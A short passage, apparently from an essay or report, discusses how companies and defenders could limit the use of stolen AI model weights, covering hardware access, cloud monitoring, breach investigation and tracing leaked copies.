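Defenders could limit access to the hardware needed to run stolen weights, an option they did not have with exploits. Websites could remove copies of the weights, and cloud companies could refuse to run them. Determined users would still share the files privately, and a compressed or altered copy would be harder to spot. But a criminal without a data centre would have to rent or steal chips. LB.ua reports that some groups already install their own models on companies' hacked cloud servers. Companies could therefore make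 a leaked model harder to use by protecting their AI servers and watching for unexplained bills.

Before storing a new model in the same place, the developer would also need to find out how the thief got in. If an extortion group or insider published one model, they might also have taken others, or the research behind them. Investigators could compare the leaked file with the developer's records of each copy to establish when and where the thief copied the model.
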